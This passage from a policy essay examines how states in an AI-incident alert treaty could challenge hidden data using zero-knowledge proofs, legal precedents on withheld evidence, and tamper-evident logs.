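Multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents, so anyone can combine B's three commitments by multiplying them. The product is 6 × 4 × 9 = 216, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 23. B then announces the totals, 8 and 12. A and C calculate 2⁸ × 3¹², divide by 23, and also get a remainder of 9. They now know the points add up to 8, but not how many hospitals there were or how long the outage lasted.

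With numbers this small, B could easily find other totals that leave a remainder of 9, so a real system would use numbers hundreds of digits long. B also has to prove that 30 hours earn three points, which takes more than addition. According to Bamberger and colleagues, general methods can turn any check that a computer can carry out on hidden data into a zero-knowledge proof, though they are often slow and specialised methods are faster. B can even keep the 8 secret by proving that the merged commitment and the commitment to its corrected score contain the same number.

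B has now proved its own mistake, which it is unlikely to do unless the treaty rewards prompt corrections. The same technique may be more useful when A accuses B of a false entry. The rules could then require B to prove that its committed records yield the 6 it entered. Because the records don't yield 6, B has almost no chance of producing a valid proof. It can admit the mistake or refuse to answer, and what a tribunal may conclude from a refusal is an old legal question.

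A minister who wanted a score of 6 would therefore have to get the records altered before B committed to them, which takes more people and planning than changing the score alone. If the minister succeeds, B can produce a valid proof that its doctored records yield a 6.

### A proof about the wrong records

Bamberger and colleagues say that if a party runs a zero-knowledge proof on false data, whether by mistake or on purpose, the outcome is "meaningless" for the legal dispute. They say the commitment must come with two guarantees. The first is that it fixes a single set of data, which mathematics can ensure. The second is that this is the data at issue in the case, and for that they rely on ordinary methods such as existing records, audits, third-party attestation and the threat of punishment for perjury. In B's case, signatures from the hospitals would help.

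They also set conditions that the dispute must meet before any proof is possible. The data must be well defined, with only one way to read it. The parties must specify what they will disclose about it and agree beforehand on the exact statement to prove. The claim that an outage lasted 30 hours can meet these conditions if everyone agrees when an outage starts, but the claim that an AI agent caused it probably can't, because deciding the cause may take judgement. The states could reduce such a question to something a program can check, such as whether the agent's account issued the last command before the failure, but the answer might not settle the original question.

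Fixing everything in advance prevents a party from tampering with the data or the rule later, but it also makes honest mistakes harder to correct. Bamberger and colleagues call this drawback stickiness, and suggest that users may need procedures for reopening their commitments when something unforeseen happens. The correction procedure above is one of these, and it lets B replace its score because the records can show what the score should have been. If the records themselves are wrong, for example because a hospital reported the wrong day, B has no earlier evidence to prove the correction.

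### When the accuser has secrets too

A may have evidence of its own. Suppose its intelligence service traced 12 connections between the rogue agent and hospitals in B during the week of the missed alert. If B's records contain all 12, they look fairly complete. If they contain only three, the discrepancy needs an explanation. But A doesn't want B to know how closely it was watching, and B doesn't want to show A its logs.

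Bamberger and colleagues describe a similar case in which a company accuses a competitor of stealing its customer list. A court wants to know how many customers the two lists share, and there are three ways to find out.

| Arrangement | What the accuser does | What the accused does | Applied to A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy for the accuser | Commits to its list and proves how many records match | Shows its list to the accuser | B gives A its logs |
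| Privacy for the accused | Shows its list to the accused | Commits to its list and proves how many records match | A tells B what it saw |
| Privacy for both | Commits to its list | Commits to its list | The two compute and prove the number of matches together |

They leave the choice to the court and the parties. Rivals would almost certainly insist on privacy for both sides. That requires secure multiparty computation as well as proofs, and the cooperation of a state that would rather not take part. In a dispute with an ally, A might hand over the 12 connections and let B produce the proof.

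Real records rarely match character by character. B's clocks may be two seconds off, or a hospital may have logged one long connection as three short ones. Bamberger and colleagues propose that an expert who sees neither side's data write a test for whether two records are similar enough. The program then applies the test to the hidden records.

An expert who has seen confidential data could later pass it on. This is a reason to keep the expert away from the data, and it is also an argument against custodians. In a dispute over source code between Calendar Research and the ticket seller StubHub, the companies showed confidential information to a neutral settlement expert. After the talks failed, StubHub tried to hire the expert as its own witness, and the court disqualified the expert. An expert who has only written a matching test has no confidential information to disclose.

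A match of three out of 12 still doesn't prove that B lied. B may have failed to notice the other nine connections, or A may have made them up. A can protect itself against that last suspicion by committing to its list during the week in question, before it knows there will be a dispute. Bamberger and colleagues likewise claim only that a proof helps the parties analyse evidence, which a court then has to weigh to decide whether a theft took place.

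### Questions that nobody thought of in advance

Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, which requires an exactly stated question, a custodian can answer questions that nobody foresaw. This advantage may be smaller than it seems if people can wait until after the event to state the questions for a proof.

American police sometimes use secret software to collect evidence. The defendant has a right to examine the evidence and the methods behind it, but the software may stop working once people know how it operates. Judges decide case by case whether to order disclosure, and Bamberger and colleagues note that prosecutors sometimes drop the charges rather than comply. In *Using Zero-Knowledge to Reconcile Law Enforcement Secrecy and Fair Trial Rights*, Bitan, Canetti and colleagues (2022) propose a third option, based on real cases in which the police had used a modified peer-to-peer file-sharing program.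 The police would add a mechanism for zero-knowledge proofs to the program. If a defence expert later challenged the evidence, the police could give full answers, and the expert could verify them independently without seeing the software.

Bitan and colleagues built a proof of concept for the idea. Their approach may be the closest existing model for challenging a joint alert, because the expert works for one side, has reason to be hostile, and doesn't have to take the other side's word for anything. A's experts could similarly ask B whether any committed record mentioned a hospital, or whether the last record of the week was complete. A would have to write each question as a program but could do so after the incident, and the proof would still refer to records that B had committed to before the incident.

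In the criminal case, the police hide a program and the defendant knows at least some of the facts about their own computer, whereas A, B and C know the program and hide the facts. A criminal court can also throw out the evidence if the police don't cooperate, but A has no such power over B unless the treaty created a tribunal and B accepted it.

Like the police, states have to install the mechanism before they collect the evidence, because they can later prove things only about what they committed to at the time. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies this idea to secret surveillance orders in the United States. In its scheme, judges, police and companies publish commitments to their actions as they act, and prove in zero knowledge that their behaviour is consistent. They also use secure multiparty computation to produce overall statistics. For the joint alert, states would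 publish a commitment every week, including weeks when nothing seems to have happened.

Bitan and colleagues consider what such a mechanism might imply even if nobody used it. Its existence arguably weakens the old excuse that a state can't answer questions without exposing its secrets. If B could easily have committed to its records every week but chose not to, that excuse is less convincing when B gives it to A.

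### What a challenge gives away

Answers that are harmless individually can reveal sensitive information in combination, so Bamberger and colleagues warn that parties who keep agreeing on new checks have to consider all the answers together. They also insist that every proof refer to the same committed data. Otherwise, B could answer one question from one version of its records and the next from another.

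The joint alert shows how quickly successive answers can reveal other states' data. After the original run, A already knows that B and C together entered between 0 and 7. A now claims that a threshold of 15 was unsuited to the case and asks for re-runs at lower thresholds to see whether one of them would have caught the incident.

| Threshold | Result | What A can infer about B and C together |
|---|---|---|
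| 15 (original run) | No alert | 0 to 7 |
| 11 | Alert | 4 to 7 |
| 13 | Alert | 6 or 7 |
| 14 | Alert | Exactly 7 |

The original run left eight possibilities, and each re-run halved them. Three yes-or-no answers are always enough to single out one of eight, because 2³ = 8. If C is A's ally and tells A that it entered 1, A also knows that B entered 6. A has learned the number that the protocol was supposed to hide, even though the protocol worked perfectly throughout.

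A could learn the same thing with one false correction to its own entry instead of three re-runs. If it changes its 7 to an 8 and the re-run at the original threshold gives an alert, the total has reached 15, so B and C together entered at least 7. A already knew that they entered at most 7, so they entered exactly 7.

This is a good reason to demand a proof with every correction, since A's committed records don't yield 8 and A couldn't prove that they do. But A could still spy by planning ahead. It could deliberately enter 7 in a week when its records do yield 8, wait for the result, and then claim to discover the mistake. Its proof would be valid, and it would get two answers about B and C instead of one.

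Asking a question can also reveal information. If A's experts ask B to prove that no attack came through a particular software supplier on Tuesday morning, B learns what A suspects and perhaps what A has seen. Bamberger and colleagues describe the same problem in merger talks, where the kind of information a company requests can reveal the company's own secrets. Their solution is to put the question inside the hidden computation, but the states would then have to block questions that extract too much without seeing them.

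### What limits on challenges would cost

The simplest limit is to allow re-runs only at the original threshold. The states could change the rule for future weeks but never apply a new rule to old entries. State A then couldn't find out whether a threshold of 14 would have warned it, and it needs that evidence to persuade the others to change the rule. The states could recover some of this evidence by testing new rules on many old weeks at once and publishing only the number of extra alerts. If a threshold of 14 would have produced three more alerts in a year, nobody could tell from the number alone which weeks they were.

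The treaty could also allow only one correction for each entry. That would prevent a state from trying one number after another, but it would not stop a spy who plans a single correction in advance. A state that found a second honest mistake in the same entry would be unable to correct it.

A yearly quota would limit the total leakage from all kinds of challenges. If each of the three states could lodge two a year, six in total, a system that produces about ten false alerts a year would leave at least four unchallenged. A state that had used up its quota by May would have to accept a wrong finding in June, however strong its case. A's rival B could also exploit the quota by causing a couple of minor false alerts in January and waiting for A to use its challenges on them before telling a serious lie later in the year.

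Professional tennis used to partly solve this problem by giving players a limited number of video challenges to line calls and taking one away only if the call turned out to be right. Under a similar rule, honest states would keep their challenges as long as they proved a real error. But a spy who deliberately enters 7 when the records yield 8 can also prove a real error, so the treaty might have to count every correction that changes a result against a state's limit, or accept some spying to keep hearings fair.

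The results of re-runs could instead go to a small tribunal, which would tell the states only whether the challenge had succeeded. For a dispute about an entry, this often reveals as much as the result itself. For a dispute about the rule, the tribunal could look at the results for several thresholds and tell the states only that the rule needed attention. Its members would then know that the total was 14, but not how it was divided. They would be custodians of a sort, but they would see one number after a challenge rather than every state's data every week.

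I expect rivals to start with tight limits, because a leak does lasting damage and a lost appeal seems hypothetical while negotiators are drafting the treaty. They may loosen those limits once a government has had to accept a finding it believes is wrong.

### Proving that nothing happened

C has the hardest case to prove. It entered a 2 in the week of the false alert and wants to show that the servers A broke into weren't spreading an attack.

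A single genuine record could prove that an attack happened, but to prove that none did, C has to account for every record. C can easily prove in zero knowledge that it committed to 5,000 incident records that week and that none of them scores above 2. But A will object that C may have left a record out.

Bamberger and colleagues discuss a defendant whose customer information is scattered across handwritten notes, voice recordings and separate files. The defendant can commit to its database, but it must also provide assurance that it uses no other source. That assurance is a promise, and its value depends on the consequences of breaking it.

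Elections have a better solution. A voter who stayed at home may need to show that a ballot in their name isn't theirs, which is also a negative claim. Basin and colleagues define Uniqueness as the property that anyone can check that each recorded ballot came from a different voter. They prove that in protocols with at most one ballot per voter, this property also protects people who didn't vote. This can work partly because an election has a limited set of voters and ballots, but nobody has a list of all the incidents that might have happened in C.

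C could draw up a list of institutions instead. If the treaty names 40 hospitals and data centres in C, each could file a signed report every week, even if only to say that it had nothing to report. C would then prove that it holds valid reports from all 40 institutions and that none of them yields more than a 2. C's claim that nothing happened would rest on 40 signed reports rather than on an absence of reports, and a missing one would be obvious.

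Institutions sometimes forget to file. If each of the 40 files on time in 98% of weeks, independently of the others, all 40 reports arrive in only about 45% of weeks (0.98⁴⁰). An honest C would then be unable to give the proof more than half the time. If each filed on time in 99.9% of weeks, C could give it in 96% of weeks, so the list is useful only if filing is close to automatic. The list also doesn't cover a company that isn't on it, or an agent that deceived the hospital's own staff.

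Inspectors could test how much the reports miss by staging some incidents. Companies sometimes plant fake entries in their databases to catch thieves, and Bamberger and colleagues note that a zero-knowledge proof can check for such an entry in a competitor's data without revealing which one it is. In the same way, inspectors could stage ten harmless incidents in C over the year, with the government's permission but without telling it when or where, and then have C prove how many of them appear in its committed records. If C's institutions missed one incident in five, all ten would appear only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), so a perfect result would be decent evidence that C notices and records incidents like the staged ones. It would be weaker evidence about incidents C wanted to hide, because its officials would have no reason to suppress the staged ones.

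## How have disputes over secret evidence been settled before?

Suppose state A suspects that the score of 6 that state B reported was false, and asks B to prove in zero knowledge that its committed records yield that score. B refuses and cites national security. Courts, inspectors and governments have dealt with refusals like this for decades, though never in a system that hides the data from every outsider. Some of their methods would still work in such a system. Others depend on a person reading the secret evidence, so the system could use them only if it let someone do that.

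### What a refusal proves

A tribunal draws an adverse inference when a party refuses to produce evidence and the tribunal concludes that the evidence would have counted against that party. The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes between states, examined the idea closely in 1999. Brazil had complained that Canada's export credit agency was subsidising Canadian regional jets, including some sold to the American airline ASA. Financing counts as a subsidy only if it benefits the recipient, for example by offering better terms than the market. The terms of the ASA deal weren't public, and Canada refused to give them to the panel that first heard the case.

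Canada argued that Brazil first had to make a convincing case from other evidence, and that the panel's rules for protecting business secrets were too weak. The Appellate Body rejected both arguments. A state that withholds evidence until it finds its opponent's case convincing is judging the case itself. Canada had also proposed the secrecy rules, and the panel had made only one change to them.

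The Appellate Body was more cautious about the consequences of refusing. It held that a panel may draw an adverse inference, but not as a punishment. The panel must weigh the refusal with the other facts, and together they have to support the conclusion. The panel had found that Brazil offered too little evidence of below-market terms. The Appellate Body wrote that it "might well have concluded" otherwise, but it let the finding stand, so Canada won the point without disclosing the information. In the same ruling, Brazil won on a different Canadian programme, which the panel had found to be an illegal export subsidy on the basis of sixteen separate facts. Brazil later brought a second case, and in 2002 another panel found that some of the agency's aircraft financing was illegal.

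If an adverse inference is a matter of logic, its strength depends on how often an honest party would refuse. Suppose a tribunal thinks there is a 30% chance that B lied. A lying B refuses to answer 90% of the time, and the other 10% of the time it has doctored its records and can answer safely. If B could answer only by handing over its logs, an honest B might refuse half the time to protect its secrets. The refusal then raises the chance that B lied to

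0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 44%.

That is a weak case. But if B could have answered with a proof that revealed almost nothing, an honest B might refuse only 5% of the time, and the same calculation gives 89%. The numbers are invented, but a refusal should be stronger evidence when honest states have less reason to refuse. Adverse inference may work better in a hidden-input system than it did against Canada, because the technology removes the best innocent explanation for a refusal. It works less well if honest states often can't produce the proof, for instance because one of their 40 hospitals forgot to file a report that week.

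### The blacked-out minutes

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) has been much more reluctant to draw conclusions from missing evidence. Bosnia sued Serbia, accusing it of genocide in the war of the 1990s, and much depended on how closely Serbia had directed the Bosnian Serb army. The minutes of Yugoslavia's Supreme Defence Council might have helped to answer that. Serbia had given the full minutes to the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which was in The Hague like the ICJ, on condition that the public saw only a redacted version.

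Bosnia asked the ICJ to obtain the full minutes, but the court declined. Bosnia's legal representative, Sakib Softić, says in IWPR's *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?* that the judges thought they already had enough evidence. In the judgment, the judges only noted Bosnia's suggestion that they could draw their own conclusions from the gaps. The court's vice-president, Awn Shawkat Al-Khasawneh, dissented. He thought the judges should at least have shifted the burden of proof or allowed inferences more freely.

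In February 2007, the court found that Serbia had breached its obligations by failing to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica and by failing to cooperate fully with the war crimes tribunal (ICJ, 2007). It did not find that Serbia had committed genocide itself.

The ICJ's statute lets the court ask a state for documents and take "formal note" of a refusal, but doesn't say what follows. When Britain withheld naval orders in the Corfu Channel case, the court drew no conclusion from the refusal. It was just as restrained in the Bosnian case, where it also required fully conclusive evidence because the charge, genocide, was so grave. A withheld document can hardly meet that standard, whatever one suspects it contains. An accusation of illegal subsidy is much less serious than one of genocide.

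A joint alert treaty could take account of this by limiting what a tribunal may infer from a refusal. If B refuses to answer, the tribunal could reasonably find that B's entry was too low and make B pay for part of the damage, but it should be more reluctant to find that a minister lied.

The treaty could also specify in advance how the tribunal should respond when a state doesn't cooperate. Neither the Canadian panel nor the ICJ had such a rule. The WTO's subsidies agreement has one, in an annex that covers a different class of subsidy from the one in the Canadian case. If a state doesn't cooperate, the panel may fill the gaps with the best information otherwise available, and it "should draw adverse inferences." Ordinarily, it also shouldn't request missing information that would help a party if that party had unreasonably refused to provide it. Under a similar rule, B couldn't stay silent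 until it saw that it was losing and then produce a convenient log.

This requires a tribunal that can ask B the question and decide whether B had a good reason not to answer, but no one has to see B's data.

### One reader whom both sides accept

In 2004 Guyana and Suriname were in arbitration over their maritime border. Suriname is a former Dutch colony, and some of the relevant papers were in the archives of the Dutch foreign ministry. Guyana wanted to see them, but Suriname objected because the files also covered national security and its other territorial disputes with Guyana. Suriname then complained that Guyana hadn't identified a single document it needed. Guyana replied that it couldn't be more precise about files it hadn't been allowed to see. A would have the same difficulty specifying which of B's logs it needed without having seen them.

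In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Order No. 1 of 18 July 2005*, the tribunal said it would ignore any document from a Dutch file that was closed to Guyana, so Suriname couldn't pick out helpful pages and hide the rest. If Suriname wanted to use a page, it had to do everything in its power to give Guyana the whole file. An independent expert who read Dutch and English would review any passages that Suriname wanted to remove.

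Both governments endorsed the law professor Hans van Houtte for this job, and the Permanent Court of Arbitration's tribunal formally appointed him in *Order No. 3* (2005). The tribunal kept the power to decide anything he couldn't resolve. In a further order, it told Suriname to cooperate fully with him.

Van Houtte reported in January 2006, and both sides received his report and had five days to comment. Suriname agreed with several of his findings, but it objected to the release of one document and denied that papers about its eastern border were relevant to a dispute about its western one. In *Order No. 5*, the tribunal adopted his recommendations and asked Suriname to open the files immediately. The order came more than 15 months after Guyana first raised the problem. Guyana couldn't see the passages that Van Houtte let Suriname withhold, but it could read his report and challenge it.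 The tribunal drew the border in 2007.

In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to its sanctions list as an associate of Al-Qaeda. Governments had to freeze his assets, and nobody showed him the evidence. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the European measure against him in 2008, largely because he had no chance to answer the case against him. Partly in response to challenges like his, the Security Council created an Ombudsperson in 2009 to review requests from people who want to be taken off the Al-Qaeda list.

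The Ombudsperson spends about four months collecting information from governments and another two discussing the case with the listed person. The office then recommends keeping or removing the name, depending on whether there is a reasonable and credible basis for the listing. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless the whole committee agrees to reject it or a member refers it to the Security Council. Some governments let the Ombudsperson see classified material. The listed person hears the substance of the allegations but doesn't see that material, and may never find out which government supplied it.

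Kadi came off the UN list in October 2012 after one of these reviews. By the early 2020s the office had completed roughly 90 cases, and about two-thirds of the petitioners had succeeded. This suggests that a reader who sees secret evidence can correct many mistakes, even without a vote. The rule on what happens after 60 days probably matters as much as the reader, because under it a government that wants to keep a name on the list has to win over others instead of blocking the removal.

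Neither procedure works if nobody is ever allowed to see an input. But B's officials can read B's files, and B could choose to show them to someone like van Houtte. That person would be a custodian of only one state's records from one disputed week. If its records are messy, B might even prefer this to a zero-knowledge proof, because a person can understand that a hospital filed its report a day late, which would make a proof fail.

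The European judges also found a rule that a court can apply without seeing the secret evidence. When they decided Kadi's case again in 2013, they accepted that governments may have good reasons to withhold evidence even from a court. The court must then decide using only what it has been given. The judges found that the reasons given for listing Kadi were either too vague or unsupported by evidence.

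A joint alert would need both this rule, which applies to the accuser, and adverse inferences, which are usually drawn against the accused. If A claims that its spies saw 12 attacks on hospitals in B but won't compare its list with B's records even in hidden form, a tribunal should ignore the claim. If A agrees to the comparison and B refuses, the tribunal should count the refusal against B.

### Leaving the verdict to governments

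The treaty that bans nuclear tests avoids putting anyone in charge of the verdict. Its monitoring network, planned at 321 stations and 16 laboratories, sends data to the International Data Centre in Vienna. (The treaty has never come into force, but the centre has operated provisionally for many years.) An event passes through the centre in several stages:

1. Software combines signals from different stations and produces three successive automatic lists of events. The earliest comes out within about two hours, and the last about 12 hours after the event.
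2. Human analysts go through the last list. They delete false events, correct times and locations, and add events that the software missed.
3. The centre sends the corrected bulletin to the member states, which also have access to the underlying data.
4. The states decide what each event was. The treaty's protocol expressly leaves the final judgement on the nature of an event to them.

The analysts correct much of the automatic list at the second stage. Nimar Arora, Stuart Russell and colleagues, who developed an alternative program around 2010, used the analysts' bulletin as their standard for testing the list. Rough figures from that period suggest that about half the events on the last automatic list were false, and that the list missed around 30% of the real ones. For every 100 events on the list, the analysts would therefore delete about 50 and add about 21, since the remaining 50 were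 only 70% of the true total of about 71. The software has improved since then, and most of these events are small earthquakes that no government would argue about. But the figures come from a well-understood field with good sensors, so they are probably a reason for caution about relying on software alone to recognise AI incidents.

In a hidden-input system, nobody could check the combined data. Each state could have its own analysts check its score before submitting it, which would catch some errors. But they couldn't compare one state's data with another's, the way the Vienna analysts compare data from different stations.

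The states could still make the final judgement themselves, though with much less evidence. In August 1997 seismic stations recorded a small event near the Russian test site on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. American officials suspected a secret nuclear test, and newspapers reported the accusation. Seismologists outside the government then used public records to show that the event happened under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometres from the test site. By November an expert panel convened by the CIA had also concluded that it wasn't a nuclear explosion.

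This false accusation between nuclear rivals was cleared up within three months because anyone could examine the data. If the same suspicion arose from a joint alert, Russia could produce its own records, but outsiders would have no other records to compare them with. Governments would then probably believe whomever they already trusted.

### Accusing without showing the evidence

A similar problem has arisen when the accuser kept its evidence secret. In 2005 the United States gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, files said to come from an Iranian laptop. The files described work on high explosives, a uranium compound and a missile warhead. The inspectors could read them and ask Iran about them, but the agency reported in 2008 that it had received much of the material only in electronic form and wasn't authorised to give Iran copies.

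Iran replied that the files were forgeries, pointing out that they lacked the expected security markings and that electronic files are easy to fabricate. It also complained that it couldn't properly answer documents it hadn't been given. The IAEA acted as custodian, and its skilled staff compared the files with information from more than ten countries and with its inspectors' own findings. This persuaded many governments, but not Iran.

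In December 2015 the agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated programme of weapons-related work before the end of 2003, and that some work had continued until 2009. Iran rejected the conclusion about weapons. The agency's board closed the matter the same month, as part of the arrangements for Iran's nuclear deal with six world powers. The dispute was therefore settled by a political deal, although the two sides still disagreed about the facts.

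The argument returned after inspectors found uranium particles at places Iran hadn't declared. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Iran again called the finding political. Israel attacked Iran the next day. Better evidence had made the accusation harder to dismiss, but there was still no agreed way to resolve the dispute.

The dispute over the Russian 9M729 missile lasted five years. A 1987 treaty between Washington and Moscow banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and its inspections had ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. It didn't publicly name the missile until late 2017, and Russia said it couldn't respond to such vague charges. The United States had a reason to be vague, because details of the tests could reveal how it had monitored them.

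In November 2018 Dan Coats, the American intelligence chief, finally described how Russia had supposedly hidden the violation. It had first tested the missile from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It had then tested the same missile from a mobile ground launcher, but to less than 500 kilometres. Each test could look legal on its own, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

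America's NATO allies backed the accusation, and the Dutch government said its own intelligence confirmed it. In January 2019 Russia showed the missile's launch canister to journalists and foreign officials near Moscow and put the maximum range at 480 kilometres. The Americans stayed away because seeing the canister wouldn't show how far the missile could fly. The United States left the treaty that August. In October 2025 Ukraine said that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukrainian targets, and a Ukrainian official told reporters that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. If so, the Americans were right about the range, but this evidence emerged six years after they left the treaty.

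A hidden-input system could easily end up in the same position. It would announce "alert", B would dispute it, and A would repeat that the mathematics was sound. Cryptography could have weakened a few of the excuses in these cases. If the United States had published a commitment to the laptop files in 2005, it could have shown later that nobody had altered them since, but not that Iranians wrote them. The Dutch confirmation may be a more useful model, because an ally with its own sources is harder to dismiss than one that only read the American file. A system with three members may have no such ally.

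### When the machine gets the benefit of the doubt

From 1999 the British Post Office used Horizon, an accounting program run by the IT company Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmasters who ran the branches, and it prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. More than 900 people were convicted in cases based on Horizon data, most of them brought by the Post Office itself. Some went to prison, and several killed themselves.

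English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the machine had worked correctly. Parliament replaced that requirement with the presumption because it seemed burdensome and not very useful. The presumption seems fair for a clock or a speedometer, but it caused great harm in the Post Office Horizon cases because the people who had to point to a fault in the software had little access to the records that would have revealed one.

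Seema Misra ran a Post Office branch in Surrey and was accused of stealing about £74,000. Before her trial in 2010 she repeatedly asked for more of the Horizon data, and judges refused to stop the case when she didn't get everything she asked for. A jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors in Horizon. In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction and 38 others in April 2021, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute.

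Changing the presumption has taken longer. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how courts should treat records produced by software, and suggested leaving out routine evidence such as text messages and breathalyser readings. One difficulty is that a strict rule could let every drunk driver dispute the breathalyser's source code, but a lenient one might fail to catch another case like Horizon. The call for evidence doesn't commit the government to either kind of rule.

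American courts have sometimes protected the secrecy of police software even more strongly. *Law Enforcement Privilege* (Wexler, 2025) examines the doctrine that allows this. In one Ohio case, a surveillance program's output was the only evidence for several charges, yet the judge refused to let the defence test a copy of the program.

Wexler argues that judges should ask how carefully the police guarded a method before the dispute, rather than whether disclosing it would help criminals, because almost any disclosure might. In her view, if a court order can protect the information at least as well as the police did, the judge should normally order disclosure. Both sides can argue about this in public without revealing the secret, because they only need to discuss who had access to it.

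A tribunal could ask B the same question. If 200 employees of a private contractor can read B's hospital logs, B can't convincingly claim that letting one expert read them in a locked room would endanger national security. If only six officials have ever seen them, B has a stronger argument for offering only a zero-knowledge proof.

In a hidden-input system, the Horizon problem would arise in the entries rather than the computation. If the treaty presumes B's 6 is true until A shows otherwise, A has to find an error in records that only B can read, which is roughly the position Misra was in. The valid proof attached to "no alert" may make this worse, because officials who don't know exactly what it covers might take it as proof that nothing happened.

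### Which of these rules could a joint alert use?

| Method | Who reads the secret evidence? | What decides the dispute? | Would it work with hidden inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse inference | Nobody has to | A rule about proof | Yes, especially if a safe way to answer exists |
| Ignoring undisclosed evidence, as in Kadi's second case | Nobody has to | A rule about proof | Yes |
| Independent expert or Ombudsperson | One trusted person | A human reader's findings | Only if the accused state opens its file |
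| Test-ban bulletin | Analysts and all member states | Political judgement | The judgement would, but not the analysts' review |
| Accusation without disclosure | The accuser and those it chooses | Political judgement | Yes, but as badly as before |
| Presuming that the machine is right | Only its operator | A rule about proof | Yes, but it would protect false entries |

The rules about proof are the easiest to transfer. In the case of the missed alert, A might first have to point to something that others can check, such as newspaper reports that four hospitals in B lost their computers. B would then have 30 days to prove that its committed records yield the 6 it entered. If its records were too untidy for a proof, it could show them to an expert whom both sides accept. If it did neither, the compensation fund would recover from B what it paid A. A's evidence would not count if A refused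 to submit it to a hidden comparison.

We can use the earlier numbers to estimate how often this would be unfair. Out of 100 challenges, B has lied in 30. It refuses to answer in 27 of those, and in the other three it has doctored its records and is not caught. Of the 70 challenges where B was honest, it refuses in 3.5. About 11% of all refusals (3.5 out of 30.5) would therefore come from an honest state, which would have to pay anyway. Governments may accept that error rate when only money is at stake, and the option of an expert should reduce it. But it seems far too high for a public finding that B deceived its partners.

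The treaty also has to say who decides whether A's newspaper reports were enough to start the 30 days. A rule about the burden of proof is little use to A if a powerful state can stop the tribunal that applies it from working. The WTO's Appellate Body lost the ability to hear appeals in December 2019, after the United States had blocked the appointment of new members for several years. The negotiators could make this step more automatic by having each state deposit money in advance and letting any two of the three start the 30 days. B would then lose its deposit if no valid proof appeared on the bulletin board in time, without anyone having to take B to court. But A and C could be allies, and could start the 30 days against B as often as they liked.

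## What can audit logs prove, and what can they not?

If B has 30 days to post a valid proof, it matters who keeps the calendar. An operator who could secretly edit the bulletin board could delete B's proof, and B would lose its deposit. The states therefore need a log that nobody can rewrite unnoticed. Such a log can record dates and procedures precisely without exposing any state's score. For the week of the missed alert, it might contain these lines:

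| Line | Time | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 811 | Monday, 09:00 | The rule (alert at 15 or more) and the program's fingerprint, signed by all three states |
| 812 | Friday, 10:02 | A's commitments to its score and its incident records |
| 813 | Friday, 10:09 | B's commitments |
| 814 | Friday, 10:15 | C's commitments |
| 815 | Friday, 16:31 | B withdraws its score and commits to a new one |
| 816 | Friday, 17:00 | "No alert", with the proof or attestation |
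| 817 | Tuesday, 11:30 | A's challenge, with the operator's receipt |

Nobody can work out the scores (7, 6 and 1) from these lines. A can see that B replaced its score half an hour before the deadline, but not whether the new one was higher or lower.

### How to make a log hard to rewrite

The usual method gives each line a fingerprint that depends on the line itself and the previous line's fingerprint. In a toy version where each line is a number, the new fingerprint is three times the previous one plus the new number, with only the last two digits kept.

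| Original line | Fingerprint | Line after tampering | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 45 | 81 | 44 | 80 |
| 8 | 51 | 8 | 48 |
| 31 | 84 | 31 | 75 |

The operator signs each new fingerprint and sends it to the states. If A has kept the signed 84, the operator can't pass off the altered log, whose last fingerprint is 75, as the original. With this toy rule, the operator could hide the change by also replacing the 8 with an 11. Real hash functions produce much longer fingerprints, and nobody knows a practical way to find a replacement that gives the same fingerprint.

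Checking an old line in such a chain is slow, because A has to recalculate every fingerprint from that line to the newest. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimate that checking one line in a log of 80 million could take 800 megabytes of data, compared with 3 kilobytes in their own design. Their design uses a hash tree, in which the computer combines the fingerprints of the lines in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one fingerprint is left at the top, which the operator signs. A change to any line changes the fingerprints above it, all the way to the top (transparency.dev, *Verifiable data structures*).

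To check that the third line of an eight-line log is really there, A does the following:

1. It calculates the fingerprint of line 3.
2. It gets the fingerprint of line 4 from the operator and combines the two.
3. It gets the combined fingerprint of lines 1 and 2 and adds that, so that the result covers lines 1 to 4.
4. It gets the combined fingerprint of lines 5 to 8, adds that too, and compares the result with the signed fingerprint at the top.

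The operator had to supply three fingerprints for eight lines. Each doubling of the log adds one more, so a log of about a million lines (2²⁰ = 1,048,576) needs 20 fingerprints. At the joint alert's seven lines a week, the log would take more than 2,700 years to reach that length. The short proofs would be more useful if institutions filed their reports directly. If 40 institutions in each of the three states filed hourly, they would add about a million lines a year.

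A also needs to know that the operator has only added lines since A last looked. Suppose A holds the signed top fingerprint of a log with three lines, and the log now has seven. The operator sends the combined fingerprint of lines 1 and 2, the fingerprints of lines 3 and 4, the combined fingerprint of lines 5 and 6, and the fingerprint of line 7. A rebuilds the old top fingerprint from the values for lines 1 to 3, and the new one from all five values. If both match the top fingerprints the operator signed, the new log starts with the same three lines as the old one.

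### Different logs for different states

A dishonest operator could still keep two logs. The log it shows to C records B's proof arriving on day 29, while the log it shows to A has no record of the proof. A would demand B's deposit and C would object, and each log would pass every check when examined alone.

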